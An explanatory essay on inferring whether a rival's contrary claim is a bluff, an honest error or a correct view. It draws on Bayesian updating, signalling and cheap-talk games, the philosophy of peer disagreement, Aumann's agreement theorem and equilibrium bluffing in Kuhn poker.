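# Inferring a Rival's Honesty When Neither Side Can Check the Other's Claims

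## Four explanations for a rival's contrary claim

Inferring a rival's honesty is a problem of weighing testimony when the two sides disagree and neither can check the other's claims. Game theory covers part of the problem as signalling, the philosophy of lying covers another part, and probability theory supplies the arithmetic. A contrary claim can have several explanations, which call for different responses. A listener should usually hold firm if the rival is bluffing, but give way if the mistake is the listener's own.

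A chess player with a king and queen against a king and rook says "this position is won for me", and the opponent disagrees. In chess, "won" means that the player can force victory against any defence, so the claim is true or false whatever either player thinks. With best play the queen beats the rook from nearly every position, but in a few the side with the rook can draw by endless checks or stalemate. Even a won position can take 31 accurate moves to capture the rook or give checkmate, so the players are unlikely to settle the matter by talking.

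The rival is the player who makes the claim, and the listener is the player who doubts it. The rival may be bluffing, which means making a claim, or acting in a way that implies one, without believing it. In this case, the rival has seen the stalemate trick and hopes the listener will resign before finding it. In an honest error, the rival believes a false claim, perhaps because they learned that queens beat rooks and never met the exceptions. In an own error, the listener has made a mistake they could find by rechecking with the means available, such as overlooking a square where the attacking king can hide from the checks. In the case of superior ability, the rival is right for reasons that the listener could not find or follow with those means.

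The line between a listener's own error and a rival's superior ability depends on the listener's tools. Computers had solved the queen-against-rook ending by 1978, and a listener with the resulting database can now look up what a strong player of 1970 might never have found. The database also showed that a person can make a true claim without being able to demonstrate it. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen against a program that defended from the database. Perfect play would have won from his starting position in 31 moves, but after 45 he saw that he could not finish within the fifty that the rules allow.

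### Whether the rival believes it, and whether it is true

The four explanations address two separate questions: whether the rival is saying what it believes (honesty) and whether what it says is true (accuracy).

| | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival believes it** | Honest error | Own error, or superior ability |
| **The rival does not believe it** | Bluff | Bluff that is true by accident |

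Most philosophers who define lying distinguish it from saying something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, which requires a liar to believe the statement is false but allows the statement to be true. Its example of an accidentally true lie comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Guards in the Spanish Civil War interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact there, and the guards arrest him.

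In the chess version, the rival believes that the stalemate trick saves the rook and claims a win anyway, but has overlooked a way round the trick. A listener who somehow learned that the rival was bluffing would know that the rival doesn't believe the claim. That is good evidence against the claim only if the rival plays well.

"Bluff" is in one respect a wider word than "lie". The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so a person who wears a police uniform without being an officer deceives people but does not lie to them. A big bet on a weak poker hand is not a statement either, but it is a bluff. Honesty is narrower than good faith. In a joke that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a traveller says that he is going to Pinsk. His companion calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to suggest Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. The traveller said what he believed,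 though he may well have meant to mislead.

### Bayes' rule and the bare fact of disagreement

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift the balance between two explanations. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. A ratio of 4 quadruples the odds. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however striking it seems.

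The likelihood ratios for the bare fact of disagreement are all close to 1. A bluffer says "won" because the listener might resign, while a mistaken rival and a correct one both say it because they believe it. Each explanation predicts the same claim, so hearing it gives the listener little help in choosing among them.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) calls a disagreement honest when the parties respect each other's abilities and each takes the other's stated opinion as a best estimate of the truth. Under those conditions, a differing opinion suggests that the other person knows things the listener does not, so the listener should become less sure. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem formalises this idea by proving that honest reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. How much less sure the listener should become depends on the priors, which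 people tend to set in their own favour. The paper cites a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. A listener with this bias will start by underestimating their own chance of being wrong.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. With only the claim as evidence, the listener gives bluff a probability of 0.2, honest error 0.3, the listener's own error 0.3 and superior ability 0.2. For simplicity, suppose that every bluff is false.

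The listener then offers a bet on the claim, to be settled after the game by checking the chess database, and the rival accepts. A bluffer would accept with probability 0.2, because bluffers expect to lose. An honest but mistaken rival would accept with probability 0.8. A rival who is right would accept with probability 0.9, assuming that people who are right are on average slightly more confident. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.04, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.18, which add up to 0.73. Dividing each product by 0.73 gives the new probabilities.

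Next the listener rechecks the position and again concludes that it is not won. If the listener had made a findable slip, the recheck would probably have exposed it, so the chance of reaching the same answer was only 0.3. Under each of the other explanations, the chance was 0.95. This includes superior ability, since by definition the rival's reasons are then ones the listener cannot find.

| | Prior | Likelihood of the bet | After the bet | Likelihood of the recheck | After the recheck |
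|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Honest error | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Own error | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Superior ability | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The bet counts heavily against a bluff. The odds of bluff to honest error began at 2:3, and the likelihood ratio was 0.2 to 0.8, or one quarter, so the new odds are 1:6. The recheck counts similarly against own error. The odds of honest error to superior ability barely changed, falling from 3:2 to 4:3 after the bet and staying there after the recheck.

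Adding up the rows for each question shows that the probability that the rival believes the claim has risen from 0.80 to 0.93. The probability that the claim is true started at 0.50, rose to 0.62 after the bet, and fell to 0.49 after the recheck. The two pieces of evidence have made the listener considerably more confident that the rival is honest, but about as uncertain as before whether the claim about the board position is true.

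If the rival had refused the bet, the probability of a bluff would have risen from 0.20 to 0.59. That figure depends on the assumption that honest people seldom refuse. Many honest people dislike gambling, so a listener who allows for this would treat a refusal as weaker evidence of a bluff.

### Costly signals

The bet is a costly signal, meaning an act that carries information because it would cost a liar more than an honest party. At even odds on a stake of 100, a rival who gives the claim a 90 per cent chance of being true expects to gain 80, while one who gives it a 10 per cent chance expects to lose 80.

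Kant proposed the same test in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011), he describes people who state their views with complete assurance until somebody proposes a wager: "A bet disconcerts him." Some are sure enough to stake one ducat but not ten. The size of the stake therefore matters. In the worked example, the probability of a bluffer making a trivial bet would have been much nearer to 0.8 than to 0.2. Kant offered betting as a test of firm belief, and Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, accordingly treats it as a touchstone of subjective conviction. It can test only conviction, because a rival who is 90 per cent sure and wrong expects to gain the same 80 as one who is 90 per cent sure and right.

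Some signals do sort people by ability. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) reviews the standard case, Michael Spence's model of education. An employer can see a worker's education but not the worker's skill. If study comes more easily to skilled workers, they can get more education than unskilled workers would be willing to match, and the employer can infer skill from the diploma. Warranties work in a similar way for makers of reliable goods, as large antlers do for strong deer. All these signals must be harder or more expensive for some types to send than for others. When every type sends the same signal, the receiver learns nothing from it.

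An unskilled worker finds the coursework hard whether or not he thinks he is gifted. The bet lacks this property, so a listener who wants to tell honest error from superior ability needs evidence that has it, either a hard task of the same kind that the rival must perform or a track record of past claims whose outcomes later became known. Even then, success is stronger evidence than failure. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a given level of skill by playing but cannot prove that he can play no better, since the audience may suspect him of playing badly on purpose. Browne's failure against the database was not deliberate, but the position was still winnable.

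### Cheap talk

A rival's claim that "this position is won for me" is cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and that the receiver cannot check. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be worth something. The listener's response does affect payoffs, so a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth.

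Farrell and Rabin give two examples in which Sally knows her own ability and a firm must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. In the first, Sally would be bored in the easy job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding job if she isn't. She and the firm want the same match, so she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim to be able either way, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin write that listeners in practice ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

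Most real cases fall between the two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic treatment of these. Suppose that Sally's ability is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm wants to estimate it correctly, and Sally would like the estimate to be a little too high, at *t* + *b*. Her exact figures cannot stay honest, because she would add *b* if the firm took them at face value, and more if it discounted them. She can still be honest about a range, though. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, Sally reports only which of several ranges her ability falls in. She does not exaggerate, because claiming the next range up would push the firm's estimate too far above the one she wants.

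Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out the ranges for the case where each side's loss grows with the square of the error. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.05, Sally can have at most three distinct messages. With *b* = 0.1, she can have at most two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead the firm to estimates of 0.15 and 0.65. If her ability is 0.3, she would like the firm to estimate it at 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so she has no reason to prefer either message. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one range is left, and her message gives the firm no information.

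In general, the further the parties' interests diverge, the less a free message can convey. The theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

When interests are fully opposed, a free message conveys nothing useful. Crawford (2017) explains why in *Modeling Strategic Communication*. If the message carried information, the receiver would gain by acting on it. When one side's gain is the other's loss, that would hurt the sender, who would do better to send a meaningless message. The interests must be exactly opposed, since, as Wolitzky notes, the result does not extend to parties who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Two chess players who care only about the outcome of their game have exactly opposed interests, so a rival's announcement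 should not change the listener's odds. The same words deserve more weight after the game, if the players review it together and both want to know what was really there.

People can be more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5. The sender's ideal action was 0, 1 or 2 steps above the receiver's. With no gap, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. Communication got worse as the gap widened, as Sobel and Crawford had predicted. But at a gap of 2, where the theory predicts messages unrelated to the number, the messages still tracked it, with some exaggeration. Receivers trusted the messages more than even this extra honesty justified.

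Signals that are easy to fake can mislead outright enemies too. Before D-Day the Allies faked preparations for a landing at Calais, and the Germans believed them. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao assumes that an enemy's signal must be false, so he takes the fires for a feint and is caught. Crawford's explanation is that people reason only a few steps about each other, starting from the literal meaning of the message, and can stop one step too early or too late.

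## Two diners who reach different totals for the same bill

A disagreement over a restaurant bill is simpler than one over a chess position. Both people can see the figures, neither has much reason to mislead the other, and a calculator would settle the question. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen uses such a case to work out what a person should believe before checking.

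Five friends finish dinner, agree to add a 20 per cent tip, and split the total evenly. Two of them, Ann and Bob, work out the shares in their heads. Ann gets $43 and Bob gets $45. They have done this many times before and usually agree. When they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Neither has drunk more wine than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen argues that Ann should move towards Bob's answer until she gives the two figures roughly equal probability.

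Bob or Ann has probably made an honest mistake, which is easy to do. If the bill were $178, each share would be $42.72, or $43 rounded up, but a diner who remembered the bill as $187 would get $45. Because their records are equal, superior ability is an unlikely explanation. A bluff is also unlikely, unless Bob is collecting cash from the others and paying by card, in which case the higher figure would leave him $8 better off.

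Suppose Ann and Bob each get 99 per cent of these sums right, independently of each other. Only Ann makes a mistake on 0.99 per cent of evenings, and only Bob does on another 0.99 per cent. On at most 0.01 per cent, they both make mistakes and reach different totals. So when they disagree, Ann's chance of being right falls from 99 per cent to just under 50 per cent.

Being able to follow her own reasoning and not Bob's doesn't give Ann a reason to favor her own total either. Christensen illustrates this with two equally good weather forecasters who study the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55 per cent and the other at 45. Before starting work, both would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to have made the mistake. Each now has an argument they find convincing, but both knew in advance that they would.

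### Giving a peer's answer equal weight

Bob is what philosophers call Ann's epistemic peer, meaning that he has the same evidence and is as good as she is at judging it. Conciliatory positions require a person to change her mind considerably when a peer disagrees, while steadfast positions often let her keep her view. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends a conciliatory rule that he calls the equal weight view. Under this rule, Ann should set aside her reasoning about the bill and ask how likely she would be to be right if she and Bob disagreed in these circumstances. For the ordinary bill, the answer is 50 per cent.

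In Elga's main argument, Ann and Bob watch a long series of close horse races, never learn the official results, and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose Ann could reasonably be 70 per cent confident in her own judgement each time they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, because Ann has compared Bob's opinions only with her own.

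In *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, Fakhri (2021) objects that Elga assumes, without giving a reason, that evidence about which horse won a race is also evidence about who judges races well. The assumption looks safe in this case, though, because if Ann is 70 per cent sure that Horse A won, she must be at least 70 per cent sure that Bob, who named Horse B, was wrong.

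Thomas Kelly, who defends a steadfast position, objects for a different reason. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One peer reads it correctly and says 0.2, while the other misreads it and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both reach 0.5. Kelly thinks it implausible that both are rationally required to concede equally when only one has made a mistake. Christensen replies in a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, that a peer's opinion is only one piece of evidence. The peer who said 0.2 has responded properly to the other's opinion, which happened to be misleading evidence. The peer who said 0.8 has also responded properly to the disagreement but still hasn't corrected the original mistake, so 0.5 is not a fully reasonable belief for that person.

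Kelly's complaint is fair when an outsider judges the two peers, but it is harder for Ann to use as advice, because she can't follow "hold firm if you reasoned correctly" without knowing whether she did.

Conciliation does not always mean averaging. Christensen imagines being 92 per cent confident of something, after allowing for the chance that he has made a mistake, and then learning that a peer is 91 per cent confident. His confidence should go up, because the peer's opinion makes a mistake less likely.

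### A share larger than the whole bill

In Christensen's extreme version, Bob says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Ann hardly needs to change her mind, but she needs a better reason than "it's $43, so he's wrong", because the same reasoning would let her dismiss an answer of $45.

Great confidence is not a sufficient reason either. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each showing three numbers that add up to the holder's entry. Ann adds the numbers on Bob's ticket, compares the total with the winning number, and finds no match. Bob then does the same and says he has won. Ann was right to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure the ticket had lost, but she should now be much less sure, because Bob is as good at adding as she is and a random slip would rarely produce exactly the winning number.

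Christensen explains the $450 case by saying that Ann has a second argument, that one share cannot be larger than the total. Schoolchildren learn this sort of sense check, and it is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. Bob has probably not made it. If Ann had reached $450 herself and then made the check, she would have thrown her answer out. The best explanation is therefore that Bob made an honest error, and Ann can reject his figure without suspecting him of lying.

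Fakhri answers that even if we stipulate that neither diner made the check, Ann would still seem right to hold firm. Elga's rule works better for this version. Elga discusses a similar dispute, over $28 and $280, in which one diner finds the other's answer insane. Before doing the sum, Ann would have said that if Bob's answer struck her as insane, he was more likely to be wrong. If Bob found her answer equally insane, and each of them had been wrong in half of their past disputes of that kind, they would again be equally likely to be wrong.

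### When a joke or a lie becomes the better explanation

Suppose Ann points out to Bob that his answer of $450 exceeds the bill, and Bob replies that he has thought of that and stands by his answer. An honest slip is now hard to believe, and a joke, a lie or some kind of mental impairment becomes more likely by comparison.

Christensen analyses this kind of inference with a case in which the answers are again $43 and $45. This time Ann works out the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it in several ways on a reliable calculator. She gets $43 every time. Bob seems to have been just as careful, and assures her that he got $45 every time. Two careful people would almost never reach different answers to such an easy sum, so something odd has probably happened. Bob may be joking, lying for fun, running a psychological experiment, or drunk and not really checking.

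The invented numbers below show why the same suspicion carries so little weight in the ordinary case. They give each explanation's probability before and after the disagreement. Ann knows that she is sober and serious.

| | Mental sum: before | Mental sum: after | Checked sum: before | Checked sum: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann slipped | 1 in 100 | 49.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Bob slipped | 1 in 100 | 49.8% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
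| Bob is joking, lying or impaired | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 98% |

The chance that Bob is playing a trick is the same in both cases. Careful checking makes a trick the leading explanation only because it nearly rules out the alternatives. Ann could have worked this out before seeing the bill, so she is not using her own answer to discredit his.

Ann's conclusion also depends on her knowing more about herself than about Bob. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that the force of a disagreement depends partly on a person's justified confidence in the disputed belief and partly on what they know about their own situation. Ann can tell that she is not exhausted or suffering side effects from medication, but she may be unable to tell this about Bob. Lackey calls such knowledge personal information. Lackey's examples concern impairment.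 Christensen extends the idea to sincerity, since Ann knows that she means what she says but can't know that Bob does.

If Bob is sincere, he can use the same reasoning against Ann. A waiter who overheard them would have no personal information about either, so he would have to consider a trick by Ann as likely as one by Bob, and his odds would stay even. Ann's odds are better than the waiter's only to the extent that she really can vouch for herself. Machuca, in *Disagreement*, argues that personal information can rarely settle real disputes in one's own favour, because people have limited or inaccurate information about themselves as well as about their opponents. A drunk diner, for example, may feel sober.

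### Besong's objection

In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong argues that Lackey's view permits dogmatism. People nearly always know more about their own state of mind than about anyone else's. So on the most natural reading of her view, a person who starts out with good reason to be very confident almost never has to change their mind because a peer disagrees.

Besong's example adapts a well-known case by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. Keith sees a man leave a library with a book hidden under his coat, and recognises him as Tom Grabit, a student he has often taught. When he calls out Tom's name, the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence, who knows Tom equally well, says it wasn't Tom. Tom had told Terence he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and Terence has also heard that Tom has an identical twin. Keith had excellent grounds for his belief, and he knows more about his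 own mental state than about Terence's. Lackey's view would therefore let Keith stay as confident as before, which Besong finds implausible.

A weaker view, which Besong attributes to Michael Bergmann, is that Keith may hold firm only if the most reasonable response is to believe that Terence is mistaken. Besong objects that this doesn't explain when that response is the most reasonable. The table suggests part of an answer. Personal information helps when it rules out ways one would otherwise be likely to be wrong. Ann's sobriety is useful after careful checking, because impairment is then one of the few ways she could still be wrong, but it is almost useless after a quick mental sum, because sober people make slips. Similarly, Keith's clear head does little to rule out a twin, who would fool him however alert he was.

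### Aumann's theorem and an exchange of estimates

Keith and Terence disagree partly because each knows things that the other doesn't. Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) applies to people with different information, provided they reason perfectly. Suppose two such people have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Suppose also that their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge, that is, both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two probabilities must then be equal, even if neither person knows the other's evidence.

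A small example shows what the theorem requires. A machine picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. Both know both sets of groups. The number is 1. Ann learns that it is in 1–3, so she estimates 1/3. Bob learns that it is in 1–4, so he estimates 1/2.

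Each can work out the other's estimate without being told. Ann knows that Bob has narrowed the number to 1–4, so his estimate must be 1/2. Bob can't tell whether Ann has narrowed it to 1–3 or 4–6, but her estimate would be 1/3 either way. They can still disagree, because the estimates are not yet common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the number could be 4. Ann would then have narrowed it to 4–6 and couldn't tell whether his estimate was 1/2 or 0, so Bob doesn't know that she knows his estimate.

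John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people in this position reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn.

| Announcement | Numbers it rules out | Numbers an onlooker still thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, for which she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, for which he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, for which she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
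| Bob: 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

Bob changes his estimate after Ann's second announcement, although she only repeats her 1/3. If she had held the group 4–6, she would have learned from his 1/2 that the number was neither 5 nor 6. She would then have known that it was 4 and announced a probability of 1. Since she didn't, he can rule out 4, and his estimate falls to 1/3.

The onlooker also helps explain the proof. Once the estimates are common knowledge, Ann's estimate is the same for every number that the onlooker still thinks possible. The onlooker, who doesn't know which is the real one, must therefore share her estimate. By the same argument, the onlooker must share Bob's. Since the onlooker has only one estimate, Ann's and Bob's must be equal.

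Agreement does not make them right, since they settle on 1/3 for a claim that is false. They also may not have pooled everything they know. Suppose Ann sees one coin toss and Bob sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Each will say 1/2 however long they exchange estimates, although together they have enough information to answer the question.

### If one announcement may be a lie

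Bob's last step depends on Ann's honesty. He crosses out 4 because she would have said 1 if she had known the number was 4. If she might have hidden this by repeating 1/3, he can't cross out 4 completely.

Suppose Bob trusts the first two announcements, but thinks that if the number were 4, Ann would lie at this point with probability *q*. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 each keep their full weight, and 4 keeps a weight of *q*. His probability that the number is 3 or 4 is then (1 + *q*) / (3 + *q*), which is 1/3 if *q* is 0, 0.355 if *q* is 0.1, and 0.43 if *q* is 0.5. If *q* is 1, Ann's announcement gives Bob no information and his probability stays at 1/2. The number is actually 1 and Ann is telling the truth, so Bob's suspicion alone is enough to keep their estimates from agreeing.

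A slight suspicion that Ann is lying produces only a small gap between her estimate and Bob's. With *q* at 0.1, Bob thinks after hearing Ann that there is a 3 per cent chance she lied. His estimate is a weighted average, with 97 per cent of the weight on 1/3 and 3 per cent on 1, the right answer if she lied. Cowen and Hanson report that, in general, if two people have a common prior and each thinks it unlikely that either is dishonest or misheard the other, their estimates can differ only by a proportionately small amount. On a yes-or-no question, if Bob would adopt Ann's estimate were he sure she was honest, his estimate can't differ from hers by more than the probability he gives to her being dishonest.

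Two friends at dinner have little room to disagree about the bill, because neither is likely to suspect the other of lying. Governments close to war can disagree much more, because each may think it quite likely that the other is lying, as when Iraq denied possessing banned weapons in 2002–2003.

### Reasoners who make mistakes

Ann and Bob have the same information about the restaurant bill, and two perfect reasoners would have got the same answer, so Aumann's theorem does not directly cover their disagreement. In work from 2003 that he and Cowen summarise, Hanson extended the theorem to people with limited computing power, whom he calls "Bayesian wannabes". A Bayesian wannabe can imagine being a perfect reasoner and wants estimates as close as possible to a perfect reasoner's.

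Hanson's result concerns quantities that have the same value in every possible state of the world, such as 213.60 divided by 5, so private information is irrelevant to them. He proved that if wannabes make a few simple calculations and would not knowingly disagree about such a quantity, they can't knowingly disagree about any matter of fact. So two wannabes who knowingly disagree about a fact can't attribute the disagreement entirely to different information, because they must also be willing to disagree about a quantity that private information doesn't affect.

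Cowen and Hanson add that people's estimates depend on their mood, their assumptions and what they happened to think of first. Ann has no reason to think that her frame of mind is the most reliable one. Bob's answer comes from a different frame of mind, so she should take it into account even when he has no information that she lacks.

### Why people go on disagreeing

Perfect reasoners with a common prior could not publicly predict which way the other would differ from them. In the number game, Ann knows at the start that Bob's estimate is 1/2. But if she announced, "My estimate is 1/3 and you will say 1/2," he would realise that she had the group 1–3 and would say 1/3, making her prediction wrong. In ordinary disputes, however, and in laboratory experiments by Hanson and William Nelson, people can openly predict such differences and still be right.

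Cowen and Hanson reject the idea that people disagree because they are lying. People sometimes exaggerate in debate, but most feel sure that they believe most of what they say, and it is hard to see how they could be wrong about that. Cowen and Hanson prefer to explain disagreement by self-favouring priors, the bias that showed in the survey of professors. In another survey, almost half of the sociologists who responded expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Chance influences then give people different opinions, and each person trusts their own.

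People condemn this habit in others. They object when a school administrator favours his own son for a prize, or when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest. They usually complain that the person sincerely holds a convenient belief without enough reason. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, meaning that they arise mainly because people break the standards of rationality they apply to others. This includes self-deception, so a salesman who has talked himself into admiring a bad product may be dishonest in this sense, even though his claim is an honest error rather than a bluff.

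Cowen and Hanson's evidence is mostly informal, including widely accepted generalisations about arguments, a few surveys, and the observation that academics who know Aumann's theorem still disagree with one another. They also estimate how many people are free of the fault. If one person in ten thousand were, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have stopped having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from relationships like those between cult members, and infer that people without the fault are extremely rare or can't recognise each other. But a thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss.

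Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as strong emotion, a personal interest in the answer, or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. Ann could then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than she does. Cowen and Hanson concede that a self-deceiving person could pick whichever signs count against the opponent.

### Whether rational people can start from different priors

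The theorem fails if rational people can have different priors. Two perfect reasoners with different priors can disagree openly forever, even if both are honest and have the same evidence. Cowen and Hanson describe a wide range of views on when this is reasonable. Aumann and John Harsanyi held that only a difference in information can justify a difference in belief. At the other extreme, some theorists treat a prior like a taste, which can't be mistaken.

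Even someone who allows priors to differ may reject priors that favour the person who holds them. Suppose Ann thinks she reasons better than Bob, but accepts that if she had been Bob, she would have thought Bob the better reasoner. Experience and education might help predict which of them is right, but her being Ann does not. Hanson also asks where priors come from. If Ann thinks chance could just as easily have given her Bob's prior and him hers, she has little reason to prefer the one she got.

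Philosophers debate a similar question, whether a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude towards a proposition. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, call the claim that it does the uniqueness thesis, and they consider the question open. Christensen tests the alternative with two doctors who have studied the same patient. One theory of the illness is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor is 65 per cent confident in the simpler theory and the second is 35 per cent confident in it, because they weigh simplicity differently. If the simpler theory is true, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the second doctor's opinion equally well. The first doctor should either think that the second has weighed the evidence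 wrongly or move towards the second's view.

Christensen once thought that the case for conciliation was closely tied to the uniqueness thesis. He later told the website 3:16 that he had come to see the two as largely separate issues. The first doctor could accept that there is more than one reasonable way to weigh simplicity, and still treat a good colleague's different diagnosis as a sign that she herself may have misread the case.

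## A poker bet that may be a bluff

Ann could almost ignore the chance that Bob was lying about the restaurant bill. A poker player facing a bet can't ignore the chance of a bluff, because good players bluff regularly. A bet implies that the bettor has the better hand, and in a simple enough game the opponent can work out exactly how often that will be false.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published such a game in 1950. Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The rival acts first and may bet one more chip or check (pass). After a bet, the listener can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the chip, and then the higher card wins. After a check, the listener can also check or bet. If the listener checks, the higher card wins the two chips. If the listener bets, the rival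 must fold or call.

Both players can compute everything in this game except the hidden card. Kuhn worked out the game's equilibria, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper about learning to exploit weak poker players, sets them out in full. In equilibrium, the rival can choose any α from 0 to 1/3, while the listener has only one strategy.

| Card | Rival, acting first | Rival, after checking and facing a bet | Listener, facing a bet | Listener, after a check |
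|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability α | Fold | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability 1/3 + α | Call with probability 1/3 | Check |
| King | Bet with probability 3α | Call | Call | Bet |

A rival who bets the jack is bluffing. The rival never bets the queen, so a listener with the king knows that any opening bet is a bluff, and a listener with the jack knows that the rival has the king. Only a listener with the queen has to guess whether the rival has the king or the jack.

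Before the bet, that listener thinks a jack and a king are equally likely. The rival bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α, so the likelihood ratio of bluff to honest bet is one third. The odds of a bluff become 1:3, a probability of 1/4, for any α above zero that the rival chooses. A call risks one chip to win the three already in the pot. Its average gain is 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0, the same as folding.

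### Why the right bluffing rate is safe

Suppose the rival bets and the listener has the queen. If the listener folds, the rival gains the two chips in the pot. If the listener calls, the rival has the king three times in four and gains three chips, and otherwise has the jack and loses one, so the average gain is also two. The listener can't reduce that average by choosing when to call, unless the choice depends on some other clue, such as the rival's expression.

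The listener could exploit any other rate. If the rival never bluffed, the listener could fold every queen, and the rival would never win an extra chip by betting with the king. If the rival bet every jack and every king, half the bets would be bluffs, and the listener would gain an average of one chip per call with the queen.

The listener has to mix as well, calling a bet with every king and a third of queens. When the rival holds the jack, the listener therefore calls two times in three. The bluff then wins two chips a third of the time and loses one chip otherwise, so it also breaks even.

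John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already explained bluffing this way in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They analysed a simplified poker in which good players bid high with strong hands and also with some weak ones. They gave two reasons for bluffing. A bluff can win the pot from a better hand, and opponents who know a player sometimes bluffs will sometimes call when that player is strong.

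A program can learn to bluff without anyone building in the idea of deceit. In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained neural networks to play Lerpa, a card game in which players can drop out of a hand before it starts. The programs learned only from the chips they won and lost, and they learned to bluff and to call one another's bluffs.

### Larger bets

The same calculation works for a bet of any size, provided that no more cards are to come, bluffs always lose when called, and honest bets always win. If the rival bets *b* into a pot of *P*, a call risks *b* to win *P* + *b*. It breaks even when the probability of a bluff is

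*b* / (*P* + 2*b*)

In Kuhn poker *P* is 2 and *b* is 1, which gives 1/4 again.

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Probability of a bluff at which calling breaks even |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 150 | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | 49.8% |

A balanced player therefore bluffs more often with large bets than with small ones. In Kant's wager, by contrast, a larger stake made an unsure speaker back down. A poker player can win by frightening the opponent into folding, so a bet is a weaker costly signal than a wager that somebody will settle. Even so, the break-even figure never reaches a half, so a balanced player's bet is always more likely to be honest than not.

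### A rival who bluffs too often

Now suppose the rival makes a mistake and bets the jack half the time and the king every time. A listener with the queen should put the chance of a bluff at 0.5 / 1.5, or 1/3. Calling then gains an average of 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a chip.

The listener can't discover from one hand that the rival bluffs too much. If the listener calls and sees a jack, the likelihood ratio is only 4/3, because this rival would show a jack a third of the time and an equilibrium player would show one a quarter of the time. A listener who started at even odds would now be 57 per cent sure that the rival bluffs too much. If the card were a king instead, the listener would be 47 per cent sure.

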